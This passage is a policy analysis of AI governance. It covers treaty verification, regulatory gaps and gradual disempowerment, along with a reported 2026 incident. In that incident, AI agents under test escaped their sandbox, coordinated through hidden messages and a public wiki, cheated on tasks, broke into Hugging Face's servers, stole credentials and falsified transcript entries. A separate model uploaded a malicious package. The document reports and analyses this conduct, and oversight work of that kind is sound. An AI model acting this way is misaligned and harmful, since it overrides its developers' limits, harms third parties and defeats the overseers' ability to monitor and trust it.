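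The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though its text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. If the auditors are good, it may make cheating on safety promises a little easier to notice, but it sets no penalty, so it hardly changes the calculations in the first table.

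The week before, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side can use it to learn how fast the other is building AI.

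Chinese state media had already rejected Amodei's call, which came with demands for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The objection has some force, because Amodei wants China to join an agreement to slow down while American policy tries to keep China behind, and a country is unlikely to sign a deal that holds it in second place. UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) reports that Xi was more restrained than Trump about the technology and said it should remain under human control.

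European governments have been more receptive to the worry. Burnham, the British prime minister, called in November for global action, and Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams into frontier laboratories, which would give legal force to a version of Amodei's first step. Finland and Norway have promoted an initiative for an international body to monitor AI. But when a group of world leaders proposed controls on AI in September, the US and China did not join, according to UNN. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Europe has less to lose from a slowdown than either country and less ability to bring one about.

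### How long treaties take

Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, suggest how long an AI treaty might take. When governments began discussing these weapons, AI had only just become good at labelling photographs. After 13 years of talks, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and it has not been decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The US proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

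Some treaties are quicker. In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain finished a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks, after five years of stalled talks. They did it by leaving out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect without the inspections they had been arguing about. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Both cases fit the repeated game, in which an agreement lasts only if each side can notice cheating in time.

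Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a duty to act, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They acknowledge that no international framework yet exists to put this duty into effect. The argument might help a lawyer in a national court, but an unenforced duty does not change what a government gains by racing to develop advanced AI.

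### What verification would require

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, have published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and would have to approve and monitor any between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs.

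The treaty relies on counting chips because inspectors cannot count model weights, which are files that anyone can copy. The chips for frontier training are expensive and specialised, developers need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Governments would first have to find the existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and then track every new chip from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

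A rough calculation may explain the choice of 16. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that the proposal uses for its cost estimates. Sixteen of them at half speed would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level, so small groups could evade the monitoring but could not easily evade the ban.

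The treaty would allow companies to keep running existing models, so inspectors would also need to tell whether the monitored chips are being used for training or for ordinary use. That is becoming harder, because much of modern training consists of running a model many times and learning from its best attempts, which can look a lot like ordinary use. The researchers want tamper-proof mechanisms on the chips to tell the two apart, but these do not exist yet, so for now inspectors would need continuous physical access.

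Better algorithms create the hardest problem for the treaty. If they cut the computation needed for a given performance threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, then after two years a training run at the banned level would match one that needs nine times as much computation today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and enforce this with interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors can find a building full of chips from its electricity use, but they can't detect this research that way. Researchers in many countries would have to stop publishing it, and their governments would have to check that they had also stopped doing it.

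Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and they offer a staged version that could begin with much less.

### The case against slowing down

Delay harms people whom AI could have helped sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, begins both essays with what AI could do for medicine. If AI brings forward a treatment that saves a million lives a year, each year of delay means a million more deaths. But delaying frontier research by a few weeks would do much less harm than this suggests, because most new medicines spend years in clinical trials that faster models would not shorten much.

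The usual objection in Washington to slowing down concerns China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the US. If the American lead is about six months, a six-month pause by the US alone would use it up. That is a good reason not to pause alone for long, but a weak reason to reject a 14-day wait, or even a single wait of 60 days.

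A slowdown could also be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep having ideas during a pause, so when it ended, a developer could train a much stronger model in one step, and overseers would have to deal with the whole change at once. The treaty would limit this by controlling the chips and the research, but a pact among companies to release models less often would not.

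Ferguson's suspicion also applies here. A limit on the speed of progress keeps companies in their current order, and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Legislators could apply the limit only to the leading developers, which would let the others catch up. The leaders would like that plan much less, and whether they still supported it would be a fair test of their motives.

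Safety researchers disagree about whether they could make good use of extra time. Amodei thinks they could not have in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine". But the next generation will teach researchers still more about the one after it, so the same reasoning could always be used to put off a slowdown until the next model. A more persuasive argument for extra time is that testers already have work to fill it. They often get a few weeks or less with a new model, and they could make good use of a few more months on each without any further breakthrough in AI.

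## How oversight performed in the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. These incidents tested every step of oversight, from noticing a problem to acting on it in time.

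### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct connection to the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

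Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack on Hugging Face were in that group. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. They found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal server and, later, reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories.

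The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and were running commands on its servers by 16:07, less than twelve hours later. No regulator could have understood the attack and ordered anything in that time. A public body could only have helped earlier, by requiring better containment or hearing about the first signs of trouble.

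### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had plenty of early warning signs. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, the agents first messaged each other on 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, agents first got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the unauthorised access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the internal server. Security staff closed the gaps they had found and let the tests restart on 7 July, but the agents got onto the internet again the next day.

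OpenAI says the leaders of the July repair did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. So the company had a warning for 46 days before the break-in, but it never reached the people who could have acted on it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving each other messages | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report shows |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet | An OpenAI team, at about this time |
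| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs the server and restarts the tests | OpenAI's security staff, but not about the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
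| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | Hugging Face, the same day |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public, and the European Commission shortly before |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces break-ins at three organisations | The public, and the Commission some time before |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | |
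| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The public |
| 24 August | The EU AI Office sends its first requests for information | More than 30 developers |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training after another suspension | The public, later that month |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had taken any of its data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, because by then the agents were attacking its internal systems too. OpenAI staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might well have identified OpenAI as the source without help.

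European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard within about a day. The officials did not say how much notice Anthropic had given.

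The record is thinner for other governments. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the maker of the server software, but no public authority. It gives no date on which any American or British agency learned of the break-in, and those agencies may have learned of it from the announcement. CAISI was in no position to lead a response because its director resigned on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened.

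The pauses in training are also hard to date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (a late phase of training by trial and reward) for the models the company meant to release next, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* noted that OpenAI did not answer when asked when the two weeks had begun. In September an internal model exploited a configuration error and briefly got onto the internet, and the company suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models again. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

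### Similar cases elsewhere

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. These models therefore had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents, which had broken through several barriers to get out. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

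CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. A July exercise run by the government testers at UK AISI also led Mythos 5 to attack real people. Four developers and a public institute had this problem within months, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

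Outsiders discovered that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but would not give the filing date. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

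### The exemption for testing

Developers of the most powerful models have had to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so until 2 August 2026, 20 days after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and described Europe's response as "silence".

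A gap in the law mattered more than the timing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Most product law works in a similar way, because testing a toaster doesn't endanger strangers. But an AI agent under test can do harm on another continent if it gets onto the internet. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

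The research model is the difficult case, because OpenAI never intended to put it on the market. Apollo Research has argued that using a model inside a company can count as putting it into service, which would end the exemption. Under that argument, testing before internal use would still be exempt, and OpenAI was testing this model when the agents escaped. However, a few staff also used it for research, so the Commission might claim that it was already in service. OpenAI could then cite another clause, which exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

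Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The agents did end up in the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to test inside one.

The Commission has a simpler argument because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. OpenAI was already selling that model, and a developer's duties for a model on the market presumably continue when it tests the model again. If only the research model had been involved, the Commission could not make this argument, even though the harm to Hugging Face could have been just as great. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the July incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

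Even when the Act applies, it is unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and passwords do not clearly fit any of these categories. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it names serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

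American law was no clearer. California's SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July agents met that definition. Federal computer crime law mostly punishes intentional access, and no person at OpenAI intended any.

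### What public bodies did

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests for information. One topic is whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The report does not list Meta or Google as subjects of the investigation.

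A request for information lets the Commission learn more before deciding whether the Act covers an escape from a test. But the process started slowly, with the first requests going out 34 days after OpenAI's announcement. In mid-October the office was still gathering facts about the three-day break-in.

In the US, members of Congress responded with proposals, including an AI Kill Switch Act publicised by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As Soares describes it, developers would need a way to suspend or shut down their models when facing severe risks. A switch might help in a worse emergency, but in July OpenAI could already stop the test at any time. The staff on call could have stopped it on 27 June but saw no reason to. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June would not have helped much either, because it restricted who could use a model and the July agents had no outside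 users.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The resulting 91-page report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many joined after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent acted as a kind of manager, handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The most worrying finding for future investigators is that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. The reviewers found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out that an agent had successfully altered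 a record.

The reviewers had better access than most outside testers get. They read about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers objected that this search might miss things, OpenAI gave them a much broader set.

The reviewers could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had held only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work. The reviewers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for some time. They also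 tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not spell out that an agent's submission to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that their assistants had deliberately deceived them, but were not confident that they would have caught it.

METR was unpaid but used OpenAI's computing credits, and the company could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from the broad terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The reviewers also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but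 an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had this concern.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs its staff saw in May and the later attack on its own systems. It also excluded its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. The report therefore explains very well what the agents did but hardly covers why the company let them continue. OpenAI's own technical report does cover the missed signals, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a sharp criticism on *LessWrong*, objects that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or the staff.

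METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It now wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

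### Did the system work?

There is a reasonable case that oversight worked. Hugging Face caught the intruders and shut them out. OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it, stopped the model, delayed its own training and invited critics to read its agents' private reasoning. It reported no effect on its customers' data, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In October METR and Redwood were still at work and had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, as one would hope from outside reviewers. No regulator had to order any of this, and a regulator probably would not have found the technical fixes faster.

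But the companies' corrections were less reliable than this suggests. The early July repair held for about a day, and another model got onto the internet in September despite all the new precautions. OpenAI estimates that its improved monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Few developers in a race would devote that much computing power to monitoring before something had gone wrong, unless a regulator required all of them to.

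The opposite reading is that public bodies heard late and only because the companies chose to tell them, and that they had no settled way to respond. The long delay was the 55 days between the team's observation in May and the discovery on 20 July. No rule on serious incidents would have applied then, because nothing serious had yet happened. The Commission learned of the incident about a day after OpenAI did, well inside the Code's five days, so a stricter deadline would have gained almost nothing.

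Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974 an airliner descended into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The US then created a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. If AI developers had had to report harmless escapes from test environments, a regulator might have known in June that agents were getting out, and could have warned Anthropic and Google to check their own tests. The regulator would have needed staff who could recognise a strange message on a server as a warning, which OpenAI's security team failed to do.

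It is easier to establish that there was no settled response. It was nobody's job to investigate. The US safety board decides for itself what to examine after an air crash, and the airline cannot limit the dates. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company under investigation chose the investigators, the period they examined and the quotations. Since 2 August the Commission has had the legal power to demand the same access or more, but its safety unit is small, and three skilled reviewers with a very large computing allowance found six days barely enough.

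One of those reviewers, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, since METR's 44 cases suggest that warnings are common. Warnings are useful only if people outside the company learn of them, and in July that depended largely on OpenAI's willingness to share information. The EU and California AI laws provide for confidential reports to officials, but neither required OpenAI to tell the public that the agents were its own.

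## When a delay becomes permanent

Hugging Face shut out the July intruders within three days, and legislators can still write the reporting rules that were missing. Regulators often act late and catch up afterwards. The US set car safety standards decades late, but carmakers have had to meet them ever since. Anyone who fears that institutions could permanently lose control of AI has to explain why regulators might not catch up this time.

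### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. The dilemma has an information half and a power half. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Collingridge's own example was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is plain, Collingridge wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". The technology has become entrenched, because people, companies and other technologies have adjusted to it until removing it would disrupt them all.

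Governments were late to regain control of leaded petrol. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, but after a short inquiry the US government let sales resume. For decades most of the evidence on safety came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory the industry funded. Genus and Stirling note that his findings determined an erroneous limit for safe exposure. American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The phase-out was easier because refiners had other ways to prevent knocking, and new cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined their catalytic converters. The delay still exposed two generations of children to lead, which damages the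 brain.

The Nazi government abolished speed limits in the 1930s to promote driving, and Germany's autobahns still have no general limit, according to a commentary on the website Resilience. West Germany imposed a 100 km/h limit during the oil crisis of 1973 but dropped it within four months. In 2019 the Bundestag voted down a limit of 130 km/h by about four to one. The signs for a limit would cost little, but many drivers and carmakers have built their habits and products around fast roads, and they vote and lobby against a limit. Even so, Germany has cut road deaths by more than 80% since 1970 through other measures.

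*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies the power half of the dilemma to AI and warns that correction may be impossible by the time harms become visible. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, and he listed warning signs that a technology would lack these qualities: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has most of these on the supply side, where developers train models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips. It can look very flexible to customers, since a company can sometimes change models in an afternoon.

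### An illustration of a closing window

A simple model shows how a delay could become permanent. All its numbers are invented. Let *C*(*t*) be the cost of reversing society's dependence on a technology *t* months after it goes on sale. It starts at *C*₀ and doubles every *D* months:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*)

Institutions can bear a cost of at most *K*. The window for reversal closes when *C*(*t*) reaches *K*, which happens at

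*t*\* = *D* · log₂(*K*/*C*₀)

The logarithm counts how many times the cost can double before it reaches the limit. Institutions keep control only if the time they take to detect a problem plus the time they take to respond is less than *t*\*.

Suppose *C*₀ is 1, *K* is 16 and *D* is 6 months. The cost can double four times, so the window closes after 24 months. In every row of the table, the regulator detects the problem at month 12.

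| Change | Response takes | Action takes effect | Window closes | Cost of reversal by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 30 | Month 24 | 32 | Too late |
| Faster response | 9 months | Month 21 | Month 24 | about 11 | In time |
| Dependence grows half as fast (*D* = 12) | 18 months | Month 30 | Month 48 | about 6 | In time |
| Institutions can bear twice the cost (*K* = 32) | 18 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | 32 | Just too late |

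Doubling *D* doubles the window, which adds 24 months here, while doubling *K* adds only one doubling period, or six months. If these assumptions are roughly right, slowing the growth of dependence would help much more than making institutions tougher. If a regulator needs 24 months to notice a problem, even an immediate response would come too late.

The model leaves out a lot. Dependence can't double forever, because a society eventually runs out of things to hand over. If the cost levels off below *K*, the window never closes, which roughly describes most technologies that regulators caught up with. The cost can also fall, as it did for leaded petrol once new cars ran without it. *K* changes too. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks, at a cost that few people would have thought bearable that January.

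A government would also weigh the drawbacks of reversal against the harm of doing nothing, and it could often restrict a technology without withdrawing it. No institution knows its *K* or *D*, so none can calculate its closing date. METR's doubling times cannot substitute for *D*, because they measure how quickly AI's capabilities grow, while *D* depends on how quickly people come to rely on AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, *D* is several years.

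A delay becomes permanent only if reversing course becomes too difficult for institutions and stays that way, either because the task gets harder or because institutions become less able to do it.

### Economic dependence

British railway companies of the 1840s built their tracks to different widths. A royal commission's trials favoured the broad gauge, but companies had already laid about seven times as much narrower track, and Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard in the Gauge Act of 1846. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the Act as a case of a single political decision steering a whole industry. Converting the broad-gauge lines took until 1892. A company that has built its work around AI would face similar conversion costs if a government withdrew the AI, since the company would have to rebuild software, rewrite contracts and hire people.

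Forecasts can create this dependence. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows, which seems to prove the planners right. AI companies could do the same by building data centres for the demand they expect and selling the capacity cheaply until customers reorganise around it.

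Dependence on AI can also create voters with a shared interest in keeping the systems running. Jedlička imagines that employees of AI companies, their suppliers and the firms that run their infrastructure could become an "AI-loyalist" bloc. The example of Germany's drivers suggests that such a bloc can be effective even when the rule it opposes would cost little.

There is little evidence on how much the economy depends on AI. The June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed little about how hard it would be to do without AI altogether, because everyone could still use other companies' models.

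### Government's own reliance on AI

The Pentagon has provided a better test. Anthropic announced a $200m defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. In March 2026, after the dispute over safeguards, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

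Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users deliberately delayed the change, and others prepared to switch back because they expected the dispute to end.

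The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was still under way. Later that month a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, and the department then confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department missed its own deadline but finished well within the contractor's estimate, even though the military was using Claude in the war with Iran when the order came.

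This is decent evidence that a determined government can drop an AI supplier within a year, but weak evidence that a government could stop using AI, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. The purpose of the reversal should also trouble anyone who hopes for more like it, because the department was removing a supplier that had insisted on safeguards.

### Losing the skill to take work back

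Staff could go back to Excel in March because they still knew how to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that people and companies will stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which may be years before it does. A student who hears that AI will soon read X-rays has good reason not to become a radiologist. If enough students make that choice, hospitals will need the AI whether or not it turns out to be good.

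The US nuclear weapons programme once lost a skill for reasons unrelated to AI. When it set out to refurbish a type of warhead in the 2000s, it needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took about a year and nearly $70m. The programme recovered the skill because it had money, time and a reason to persist, and because it had only one material to relearn.

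Skill can also fade among people who still do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before the aid arrived. A few months later, they found them in about 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients, but the fall is large.

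### Gradual disempowerment

Entrenchment raises the cost of going back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken people's ability to insist on going back, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
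3. As AI takes over those roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift the same way, people could become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and this could be permanent.

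The state is the clearest example of how this would work. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens once most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits. A government with automated forces also no longer has to consider that human police and soldiers may refuse an order.

The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make things worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since it fixes the economy by relying more on a government that has less and less reason to listen to its citizens. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet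 basic needs. In the relative form, growth could be high and crime low, so there would be few warning signs.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) supports part of the argument. It argues that individually well-behaved AI systems can still produce a harmful society together, through competition and through how institutions respond to them. Checking each model therefore cannot guarantee against this kind of loss.

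Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument and some analogies but no measurements of the process itself. Their best analogy is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so can ignore its citizens. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions that are already strong may survive citizens' loss of economic leverage. Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and almost no military service, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. A defender can answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else, and nobody has seen a state that needs almost none of its citizens.

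Jedlička objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback loop makes things worse and people lose power without much resistance. New technologies have usually met resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough for the loss to be "global and permanent", since the EU, China and the US have very different institutions. For example, the EU's labour protections might cushion the shock.

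This makes a smooth slide less likely, but the resistance might still lose. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the loom-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. It relied on human soldiers, whom Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace. Jedlička does not promise a good outcome either, and thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, before AI has done it.

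To test some of this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of GDP that come from AI, labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. They say labour's share of the US economy has been around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall in that share while output grew would be an early sign that the process had started, though it would not by itself show that voters were losing influence.

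### Institutions that survive because they are slow

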